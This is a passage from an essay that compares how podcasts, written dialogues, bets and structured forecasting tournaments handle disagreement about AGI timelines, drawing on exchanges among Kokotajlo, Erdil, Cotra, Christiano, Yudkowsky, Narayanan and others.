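| Ege Erdil, 27 November | Google DeepMind | 10% to 20% chance of runaway progress within three years; median of 2040 for full automation |

Five of the eight work for AI companies. Brown works at OpenAI, Schulman co-founded it, and Christiano and Kokotajlo used to work there. None of the eight came from a university, as Narayanan would have. Patel introduced Millidge, Schulman and O'Neill as friends he learned a lot from every time they talked. Inviting friends is a good way to get a frank and technical conversation, but the host's friends don't represent the field well.

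His first question to the three also assumed a view. He asked them to imagine that it was 2036 and billions of superintelligences had *not* transformed the world, then to give the most likely technical reason. This is quite a good question because it makes optimists think about obstacles. But Millidge called the obstacle he described unlikely, so the audience heard part of the sceptical case from somebody who didn't believe it.

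By late November, Erdil was the guest who doubted that superintelligence was near. Yet his median of 2040 was earlier than the combined forecast in the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The survey's milestone differs from Erdil's, and the researchers answered in late 2023, before most of the progress that persuaded Patel. Many of them have surely moved to earlier dates. Even so, a listener shouldn't assume that Erdil represents the late end of the field.

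The same few people also keep reappearing. Patel told his listeners that Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, had booked both Kokotajlo and Erdil for a panel in October. Between November 2024 and November 2026, Kokotajlo spoke to Undark, Douthat, Bankless and 80,000 Hours, and appeared at least twice on Patel's podcast. Someone who follows all of them may get the impression that many different people forecast AGI within a few years, when much of what they have heard comes from Kokotajlo.

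In January 2026, Patel advertised for scouts to help him find guests, at $100 an hour. He suggested they might be graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, or work in fields such as history, economics or AI. Scouts could find people he would never have met, especially if he asks them to look for people who disagree with him.

### What can insiders say, and what do hosts own?

People at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but they often can't talk about them. Patel told his three September guests that they worked at fairly open companies and so could "actually say things on the record". He interviewed Brown about a team of 10,000 agents running on a model that OpenAI had not released. Patel could not try it himself and warned that his questions would be naive.

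Companies can restrict former employees too. 80,000 Hours reported that when Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, even though refusing put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. Someone who had signed could still discuss timelines on a podcast, and listeners might never learn why they didn't criticize the company.

Guests who have left AI companies also lose access to inside information. Kokotajlo suspected that the length of task an AI can complete closely follows the length of the tasks its developers trained it on. If so, longer tasks will require much more computing power, which matters a great deal for his forecast. But he told Rodriguez that he couldn't check this because he no longer worked at one of the companies. Christiano was in a more awkward position because he had recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel made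 clear that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, so listeners knew the opinions were his own, but not whether his duties to OpenAI kept him from saying more.

Hosts have interests of their own. Patel disclosed in 2025 that he was an angel investor in Mechanize, which Erdil and Besiroglu founded to automate all work. In May 2026, he disclosed a stake in MatX, a chip company run by his guest Reiner Pope. His podcast's sponsorships have included AI products such as Google's Gemini in 2025 and Grok Bot in September 2026. Douthat mentioned that his newspaper was in a copyright dispute with OpenAI just before he brought up Kokotajlo's resignation from the company.

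Disclosure helps, but a listener may not know which way to adjust the forecast. An investor in Mechanize might want people to believe that AI will automate work soon, since that would make the company's goal seem realistic. He might equally want them to believe that the big AI companies are decades from doing so, since that would leave more for a start-up to do. In the 2025 episode Patel argued at length that the founders' timelines were too long, so his stake doesn't seem to have made him gentler with them on that subject.

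### Are experts in demand worse forecasters?

The best evidence on this comes from politics and economics. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from the 1980s until 2003. The 284 forecasters made their living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends, and they gave more than 82,000 probabilities. A typical question asked how likely something was to stay about the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock later compared the probabilities with the outcomes.

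The experts in Tetlock's study did worse as a group than if they had given each of the three possible outcomes the same probability. Those the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock also found that people who explained everything with one big idea forecast less accurately than people who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds. People with one big idea are easier to introduce and quote, so producers may prefer them as guests without meaning to choose bad forecasters.

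His result describes a tendency among hundreds of people, so fame is only weak evidence against any particular guest. It may also apply less to long podcasts than to television, because an expert with many ideas has time to explain them in three hours but not in the 30 seconds television might allow. A host could also weaken the effect by choosing guests for their forecasting record and telling the audience what it is. But guests would still be under pressure to be memorable, because a forecast that AGI will probably arrive some time between 2030 and 2060 gives the host little to put in a title.

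### How one field can look like two camps

Even if every guest is an excellent forecaster, a host can give the wrong impression of the field by booking only people with the most extreme timelines. Suppose 100 experts name the dates below, and a host invites the five with the earliest dates and the five with the latest.

| Date named for AGI | Experts | Podcast guests |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5 | 5 |
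| 2032 | 20 | 0 |
| 2036 | 50 | 0 |
| 2040 | 20 | 0 |
| 2044 | 5 | 5 |

The experts' dates have a single peak, at 2036, and 90 of the 100 experts are within four years of it. A listener who hears all ten guests will think the field has split into two equal camps, 16 years apart. The guests' dates and the experts' dates both average 2036. But debates encourage people to pick a side, and each side is eight years from 2036, while the experts are on average 2.4 years from it. The listener may also dismiss 2036 as a compromise that nobody believes, although half the experts chose it.

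The average of the guests' forecasts is reliable only if the host books as many guests with early forecasts as with late ones. With two early guests for every late one, the average would move to about 2033, even though no expert had changed their mind.

Hosts have an understandable reason to book guests with very different timelines. Two people who both expect AGI in 2036 may not have much to argue about, and listeners might learn less from them about the reasons behind their forecasts. In the spring of 2025, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander on the day they published *AI 2027*. Soon afterwards he interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, and advertised their views as a totally different scenario. The two episodes probably covered the arguments better than two episodes with moderates would have, but listeners could learn little from them about how many experts held each view.

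A host can briefly tell listeners how a guest's timelines compare with other people's. Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that theirs were longer than those of most people in San Francisco who think about AI. That was useful, though many of the people building AI live there, and local opinion may be unusual. Erdil himself mentioned that the economist Robin Hanson likes to extrapolate from how little of the economy AI has automated so far, which suggests that full automation would take centuries and makes 2045 look fairly early.

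### The case for a host with opinions

A host might do a worse job if he kept his own opinions out of an interview entirely. Patel's disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu improved the 2025 interview, where a host with no opinion might have accepted the 2045 forecast and moved on. Patel asked how much it would change their minds if AI could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil said that he expected this even sooner, and that it wouldn't matter much because booking flights is only a small part of anybody's job. Patel had considered this event important, so he asked what would change their minds instead. Besiroglu said that OpenAI earning $100 billion would not be a big surprise, but that $500 billion would change his view quite a lot.

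A host with a firm view is a good critic of guests who disagree with him, but he needs help challenging those who agree. Patel had come to expect superintelligence soon by the time he interviewed Christiano, which may be partly why the episode struck Mowshowitz as an opportunity to deliver a message.

The audience also needs to know what the host believes now. Patel wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months, and credited his debates, on and off the podcast, and AI's progress in fields such as mathematics. He thanked Thomas Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. A listener who had not read the essay's acknowledgements would not know that a colleague of one guest had helped the host with the argument he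 asked the other guest to answer.

In an episode published on 24 November, Patel answered written objections to the essay, read out by his general manager, Max Farrens. One came from Cindy Wu, who argued that Patel had skipped the hardest part of AI research: deciding what to measure and producing the data to improve it. Patel replied that there were already many good measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Farrens said he understood that part but not how AI would get the data. Patel then cited a study he had helped to pay for, which found that better data explained more of the recent progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. He said the data had improved mainly because AI researchers had found better ways to filter it and generate more of it, without needing expertise in other fields.

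Farrens asked a good follow-up question, but he had co-written the essay and was not there to defend Wu's position. Wu might have asked whether a study of public data sets could show how companies will teach AI to do jobs for which hardly any data exists.

A long recording gives guests time to correct mistakes themselves. Kokotajlo corrected Patel's description of him within minutes and told Douthat that 2027 was out of date. But guests may not notice a mistake, and neither Erdil nor Besiroglu reacted when 20 years became 30. They also can't correct a headline that an editor writes after the recording. Hosts could prevent many of these errors by sending each guest the title and summary before publication and asking whether the numbers are right.

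## Do written exchanges settle more than spoken ones?

When Patel restated Erdil's 20 years as 30, neither guest corrected him and the conversation moved on. People who argue in writing can scroll up and check. Several of the forecasters who appear on podcasts have also argued with each other in typed conversations and open letters, and two rival teams have written a joint statement. Nobody assigned them to a format, so this is not an experiment, but we can still compare where each format got further.

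### Three hours of typing

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour written conversation on the forum LessWrong in November 2023 between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. At the time, Cotra worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo for OpenAI and Erdil for Epoch. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked questions and wrote summaries. All three forecasters estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They also drew rough graphs of their probability distributions.

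Because Kokotajlo and Cotra started from one question, they spent little time defining terms. Both reasoned mainly from how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, but his estimate was lower than hers by a few factors of ten. Cotra accepted his two main reasons, but she expected to need bigger models and more tinkering because models were poor at picking up a new skill from a few examples and behaved erratically when given strange inputs. Kokotajlo wrote that they seemed to agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively, and Cotra thought this was basically right.

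Kokotajlo and Cotra did quantify part of their disagreement. Kokotajlo doubted that it would take ten years and a 10,000-fold increase in training to get from GPT-4 to an AI that could replace an OpenAI engineer and think ten times as fast. That seemed roughly right to Cotra, because since 2020 she had repeatedly overestimated how quickly impressive lab results would become valuable products. Kokotajlo thought the delays showed instead that companies need time to fix problems with their products, and that the systems themselves were capable enough.

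They also disagreed about whether transformative AI would arrive before chip supply limited scaling. In 2023, companies could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for the chip industry to expand. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before then, and Cotra thought it more likely to arrive afterwards. Habryka judged that all these differences together explained some of the gap between 4 years and 13, but not most of it.

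Erdil's forecast is easier to break down. He saw a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a compute-based model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he wrote, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. Her median was 13 years, so he must have given at least a 25% chance to an arrival within that time. Suppose she gave an 85% chance to an arrival within 40 years. Erdil's own median was 40 years, so his estimates with the model right and with it wrong must average 50% for that period, which leaves only 15% if the model was wrong. His long timeline therefore came mostly from the possibility that scaling up would fail, in which case he saw no other clear path to AGI. He stated his confidence in the compute-based view in the written dialogue, but listeners to his 2025 conversation with Barnett had to infer it.

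Written exchanges also allow good follow-up questions. Cotra argued that doubt on any point pushes a forecast beyond four years, since there is little room for it to make the forecast shorter. Erdil asked why the same wasn't true of 20 years. She replied that it might be, but that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes to society that took 20 years than that took four.

But the participants could also drop a difficult subject. The second question they had agreed on was when humanity would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions. Kokotajlo considered this scepticism a poor guide to the truth, but said he wasn't sure how to make progress on the point and suggested they discuss remote jobs instead.

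The three did agree that they would shorten their timelines substantially if an AI trained on one type of video game could quickly learn another. Barnett named this ability, called transfer, as the biggest crux 16 months later. At the end, each of the three put numbers on how far a series of dated milestones proposed by Kokotajlo would move their forecasts. Barnett never got such a number from Erdil, and time ran out before they could go into much detail.

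Readers returned to the dialogue after 2024 and found that most of it had held up. One reviewer thought nearly all the main considerations still mattered, including learning from few examples, erratic behaviour and distrust of wild conclusions. He also thought that Kokotajlo's milestones for 2024 had been somewhat too early and that progress had been substantially faster than in the future Erdil considered typical. Cotra agreed about the main considerations. Her timeline had become a lot shorter, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a person a few hours. But she still didn't have an AI that could book her flights, which she had expected to have by then.

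Kokotajlo had to explain that the milestones had never been his median forecast, which was about a year later. He had invented them to find out how people would react. So a careful reader could misread even a written scenario, but Kokotajlo could correct him because the text was still there.

Kokotajlo and Erdil came up with a bet over dinner, not in the dialogue. Kokotajlo had plenty of ideas for experiments on AI but didn't write code, so he asked when AI assistants would be able to do the engineering for most of them. He said probably within four years, while Erdil said probably not within 15. If it happened within four years, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's. Kokotajlo then posted the terms under the dialogue and asked Erdil whether they were accurate. Only Kokotajlo can judge whether the AI has done what he wanted, but because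 the terms are posted, everyone can see what he has to judge.

### Looking for something to bet on

In September 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed in a typed chat how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected AI to develop like semiconductors, cars or almost any other technology, with steady improvement and growing investment. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a more abrupt change. Christiano compared such a change to nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane was an equally good comparison.

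They also argued about how big a leap DeepMind's Go programs had been. Christiano looked up the records and wrote that the programs were five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. Two and a half hours later, he redid the calculation using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the level of 2012, and earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years' worth of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and generous measurements, he eventually settled on ten years ahead of the trend and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5". The correction helped Yudkowsky's side. On a podcast, Christiano would probably have had to stick with his first estimate.

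Yudkowsky kept arguing that AI would be different from other technologies, and Christiano wished this would lead to some prediction that could be checked "before-end-of-days". Yudkowsky had a reason not to expect early signs. He argued that someone with 95% of the technology for an artificial organism would not get even 10% of its effect on the world, because the organism couldn't yet reproduce. In the same way, AI might hardly affect the economy until it no longer needed people.

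Yudkowsky later complained that he had suggested several tests. He thought Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within four years before the world ended, or that somebody would spend $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth but couldn't find good terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

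Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest in which top school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI could win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for the gold and no figure for the hardest problem.

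Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Yudkowsky had considered a gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust him twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, that person would trust Christiano only about a tenth more than Yudkowsky, because both had expected that outcome. A reader objected that doubling anyone's weight was far too strong when neither man had studied the question much. Christiano basically agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

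Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky state a higher probability if he wanted more credit, and also emailed him, then recorded the forecast as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, a gold medal would have multiplied his weight relative to Christiano's by five instead of two. In a spoken interview, the host could have asked him how much higher than 16% his probability was and waited for an answer.

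In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced AI systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces OpenAI's announcement, in which the company said its model had worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

Even then, some people were unsure whether the bet was over. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had spoken of an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had explained why he preferred his own wording and pointed out that Yudkowsky had never corrected it. After OpenAI's announcement, two readers disagreed about whether the result counted yet. Christiano eventually confirmed the answer was yes.

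The gold is weaker evidence than it might seem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes this to bad luck with the questions. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. In 2022, a reader who had served on the jury of a similar competition warned Christiano that some years' problems suit machines, so an AI might win gold without coming close to solving the hardest one. Christiano had allowed for this, writing that a gold of this kind would move him in the same direction, but by less.

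So after nearly four years, the Olympiad had produced at most one bit of evidence about whom to trust, and little evidence about the main dispute. Christiano had written beforehand that the result wouldn't bear much on whether progress is continuous in fields where many people are competing, because few people had been working on theorem proving. He thought many other questions would bear on it, but the two of them couldn't find one on which they clearly disagreed.

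The bet that Kokotajlo and Erdil found over dinner could be more informative, because they disagreed more strongly. People learn little from even a clear bet if both sides gave similar odds. Suppose that "probably" meant 70% for Kokotajlo, and that Erdil gave a 10% chance of success in the first four years. Success in that time would then multiply the odds in Kokotajlo's favour by seven.

### Two talks and a joint statement

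Kokotajlo and Narayanan spoke on two podcasts before their teams wrote anything together. On Undark in November 2024, they both defined AGI as AI that can do every economically valuable task. Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of it by the end of 2027. Narayanan replied that people had been wrongly predicting it for 70 years. He also said a language model that was good at chess would be "categorically incapable" of adapting if somebody changed how the rook moves. An outsider could test that claim. Cotra had already written in the 2023 dialogue that GPT-4 could be taught new games, although she admitted it might have known them beforehand.

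Bankless recorded their second conversation in June 2025 for its Limitless podcast. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to describe the future he expected, and Narayanan began by saying that 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo agreed. In his scenario, AI improves rapidly inside the companies during 2027 but doesn't transform the economy until 2028. Within about ten minutes, they had found that they expected to see much the same thing over the next two years.

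They had more trouble with superintelligence. Narayanan disputed the idea itself because he thought most tasks are like writing, not chess. More computing power helps a chess player calculate, but it wouldn't do much for a writer, who is limited by what he knows about the world and by how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo answered that his definition only required an AI to be slightly better than the best people, as long as it was better at every task that mattered. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would lead to a dramatic acceleration.

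Kokotajlo then explained how his team had estimated a 25-fold speed-up of AI research. They had asked researchers how much slower their work would go with less computing power. He reasoned that an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person is rather like a company that works 30 times as fast but has a thirtieth of the computers. The team used the researchers' answers to estimate how much of the gain the shortage of computing would cancel out. He called the calculation hasty, and the team had done nothing similar for rocketry or plumbing.

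After about 35 minutes, one of the hosts said he couldn't pin down where the two men disagreed, and compared Kokotajlo's idea of AI to a demon in Pandora's box. Kokotajlo came closer to identifying the disagreement when he asked Narayanan whether he thought that superintelligence wouldn't come that soon and that, even if it did, it wouldn't transform the economy that fast. Narayanan agreed.

They found another crux when they discussed caution. Narayanan described how Air Canada had to compensate a customer who lost money because the airline's chatbot gave him false information. He expected risks like this to make companies careful about giving AI any power. Kokotajlo agreed that this was kind of true for now. But he expected that, once superintelligence existed, the president and other powerful people would insist on using it everywhere to beat China, and that Narayanan would lose the political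 argument.

The joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025 and lists 11 points on which the two teams agree. At a two-day workshop that July, members of both teams had tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they failed. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty, because someone who expects AI to take off suddenly may expect the years before that to look fairly ordinary.

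| Question | Podcast, June 2025 | Joint statement, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the milestone? | Kokotajlo: AI better than the best people at every task that matters. Narayanan: disputes the idea | "Strong AGI": AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans |
| When will it arrive? | Kokotajlo: around 2028. Narayanan: AI will change the world over decades | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Thomas Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Kapoor and Narayanan: not soon |
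| What if it comes soon? | Kokotajlo: a fully automated economy about a year later. Narayanan: only slight gains in most sectors | Both teams: AI would no longer be a normal technology |
| What happens first? | Both: 2027 will look much like 2025 | Both teams: early 2029 will probably look basically like 2025 |

The text is clearer on every row. In the third row, Narayanan also moved somewhat, accepting that things would not be normal if people developed and deployed strong AGI within the decade. But the new definition required much more than a slight advantage over people, so he didn't quite change his mind about the same claim. He and Kapoor also explained that they didn't think anyone could build strong AGI in a lab, because it would have to learn from the real world, which would slow it down.

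Narayanan gave no median in either format. On the podcast, Kokotajlo asked him whether superintelligence would arrive in the next decade, and Narayanan questioned the premise. In the statement, three authors gave years, while the other two wrote only that they did not expect strong AGI any time soon. Those two also predicted that people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years, but nobody can score that prediction before 2075.

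The authors also reached agreement partly by using vague wording. They all thought it "possible" that AI would match or beat human experts on the leading benchmarks of the day by 2027 or 2028. None would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. People who give an event a 20% chance and people who give it an 80% chance can both agree to such statements, and no outcome will prove either group wrong.

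One of their firmer predictions already looks mistaken. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year after the statement, as Alexander mentioned in his letter to Pinker, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They could reply that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problem, but most readers in 2025 would surely have taken the prediction to rule this out. Both teams underestimated AI here, so a forecast isn't safe just because opponents agree on it.

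The written statement omits some of what made the podcast useful. It includes a joint view that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems. On the podcast, the two men had disagreed about whether governments and companies would follow such a rule. That disagreement matters more for predicting what will happen, but it doesn't belong in a list of common ground.

A reader asked in the comments what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The authors had called for measurements that could tell their two futures apart and said they were working on some, but had not yet named any.

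The two teams had also published longer replies to each other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". Kokotajlo's side expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thought this would make their opponents' arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* covers why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Both sides may be right about this, but Kokotajlo had stated the disagreement in a single question on the podcast. The two sides identified their disagreement quickly by talking, then supplied the definition and most of the dates in the joint statement.

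### Holding someone to his words

Alexander issued his challenge to Pinker on the social network X on 20 September 2026. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that formal debates with an audience vote reduce complicated questions to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one and didn't find it edifying, even though his side won. Alexander had also wanted to bet money on the result, but Pinker asked whether bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than who persuades an audience.

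Pinker's criticisms are fair, and the Munk Debate vote illustrates the last of them. In his reply of 6 October, Alexander agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but he wanted to stand on a stage, read Pinker's words back to him and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

Public figures often make confident claims about AI and seldom have to revisit them, so there is a good case for confronting them. Alexander did most of this in a letter. He quoted statements that Pinker had made in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Pinker had observed that AI couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and had doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander then described what later models had done. Readers could follow his links to some of the originals and judge whether he had quoted them fairly, which a live audience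 could not have done.

On stage, Pinker would have had to respond immediately, and everyone would have noticed if he changed the subject. But the students in the mock cross-examination abandoned correct answers as well as wrong ones, so an embarrassed pause would not show that he was wrong. Alexander admitted that he would have enjoyed watching Pinker squirm. An audience might enjoy it too, but would learn more about how well Pinker handles a hostile questioner than about AI.

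A speaker's old mistakes are also limited evidence. An opponent naturally picks the worst ones, like the man in Erdil's coin example, while a fair record would include everything both men had predicted. Even if Pinker has underestimated AI three times, this is a reason to trust his doubts less, but it doesn't show whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2040.

Pinker used the same method in his second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He called his first section "Really? Really?" and opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He also quoted the authors' note about their most likely year and their medians, which is more careful than the New York Times headline.

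Yet exact quotations can still mislead. Pinker mentioned Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He remarked that Alexander had given no dates for this, then went straight on to the modal year of 2027, "about six weeks from now". A hurried reader would conclude that the authors expected everyone to die in 2027. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of very powerful AI, and in the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. Because Pinker had printed that passage, an attentive reader could spot the problem without consulting another source.

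### Who has to answer?

Writers can take their time, and nobody can make them reply. Alexander and Pinker published three letters in two months, whereas Barnett could ask Erdil a question, misunderstand the answer and have Erdil correct him within a minute. A letter-writer who wants to avoid a question can answer others instead. If he stops writing altogether, readers can't tell whether he has run out of arguments or is just busy.

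Letters also tend to grow, because each writer has to answer everything the other has raised and adds new points. Pinker's first letter took about 8 minutes to read and his second took 52. In an extreme case, the *AI 2027* team told Kapoor and Narayanan that "the strongest response we can offer their claims is our entire corpus". They then wrote a shorter reply as well, since hardly anyone would read the whole corpus to find out who was right.

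Even a long exchange of letters may leave the main question almost untouched. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, and its judge finds "more evasion than quarrel". She observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They still disagree about what intelligence is, and she complains that Alexander never explains what AI would be smarter *at*. Pinker had dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". A moderator could have asked Pinker for a probability of his own, or for the evidence that would persuade him to give one.

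Habryka did that job in the 2023 dialogue. He asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Habryka also said when he thought a subject was a distraction, and restated Erdil's position in his own words until Erdil confirmed that he had it basically right. The participants could think before answering, but they were all there at the same time, with somebody waiting for the answer. That combination probably explains more of the dialogue's success than the typing does, since Christiano and Yudkowsky also typed, for much longer, and settled less.

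Spoken debates attract attention more easily than written exchanges. Before Pinker had replied to Alexander's challenge, podcasters, debating societies and influencers had sent Alexander many offers to host the event. A written exchange can happen without a host, but readers have to be willing to finish it. One person who had tried to follow the conversations between Christiano and Yudkowsky found the series long and difficult to read, and recommended a short exchange in the comments instead.

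## Do formal forecasts and structured collaborations settle more than talk?

When Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on terms for a bet, they moved on to another subject, and nobody was there to keep them on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, instead recruits people who disagree about AI, asks them all for probabilities on the same questions and has them examine each other's reasons. Its two main projects were about the risk that AI will destroy humanity, and timelines were only one part of them. But they are probably the most thorough tests so far of whether this kind of structure helps people agree about the future of AI.

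### Four months of discussion

The Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the Institute, counts 169 forecasters, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records on questions that have resolved). They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the Institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

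Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts were more worried about every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war, but the difference was much larger for AI. Four months of discussion hardly changed these differences, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

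Readers suggested reasons. Alexander thought that many participants had never come across the arguments about AI and extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. One participant had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people considered recent AI advances hype, so he wasn't prepared to argue with them. If these explanations were right, more time and better opponents should have brought the sides closer.

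### Eight weeks with moderators

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree jointly design questions meant to separate their views. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, nine of whom were superforecasters. The other 11 participants, mainly safety researchers, were worried about AI, and the Institute expected them to put the chance above 10%.

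The sceptics did extra reading on the case for concern and questioned experts from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, tried to summarise that person's view and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran most of the calls and intervened when the online discussion became combative. The Institute paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

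The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even this small change had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, or seemed more likely to regulate it, in the months around the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly credited the project's discussions, which had persuaded them to give more weight to the possibility that AI takes control without killing everyone.

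Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well either. In a survey at the end, each group's list of the other side's best arguments was similar to the list that side gave itself. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. But the median sceptic had already spent about 20 times as long on the subject as Erdil and Barnett spent talking, so a second or third hour of interview probably wouldn't bring two guests together.

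In other fields, people who collaborate with their opponents seem to do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it, and about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a new study together. The Institute's participants got very little new evidence about AI from reading each other's comments, and no experiment could show them what the world will be like in 2100.

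### When can an answer close a gap?

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. We can identify such questions with simple arithmetic.

Suppose A gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2035 and B gives 20%. They consider whether an AI will run a café at a profit throughout 2028. Both say that AGI by 2035 would be 70% likely if it did and 10% likely if it didn't. For their forecasts to be consistent, A must think the café has a 2/3 chance of succeeding and B must think it has a 1/6 chance:

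A: 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.5

B: 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 5/6 = 0.2

At the end of 2028, A and B will agree whatever happens. Either B will have moved to A's 70%, or A will have moved to B's 10%.

Now suppose they agree on the café's chance of success, *q*, but not on what would follow from it. Call A's forecast for AGI *a*₁ if the café succeeds and *a*₀ if it fails, and B's *b*₁ and *b*₀. Then:

*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3

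*q*|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + (1 − *q*)|*a*₀ − *b*₀| ≥ 0.3

The first line is true because a person's forecast today must equal the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each is to apply. The second is true because dropping minus signs can't make a sum smaller. The left side of the second line is the gap they should expect after learning the answer, so it can't be smaller than today's 30 points.

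One of the two answers may still bring them closer. If *q* is 50%, A might say 60% after a success and 40% after a failure, while B says 40% and 0%. A success would shrink the gap to 20 points and a failure would widen it to 40, so the expected gap is still 30. The expected gap grows only if one of the answers would put B's forecast above A's.

A host who wants to know whether an event could bring two guests' forecasts closer together has to ask each of them how likely it is and how far it would move their forecast. If they give the same probability, they disagree about what the event would mean. Waiting for the outcome probably won't help with that, but talking might, and they can start straight away. If they agree about what it would mean but not about how likely it is, they may do better to write down their forecasts and wait. Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% for an Olympiad gold were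 too close for anyone to learn much from the result.

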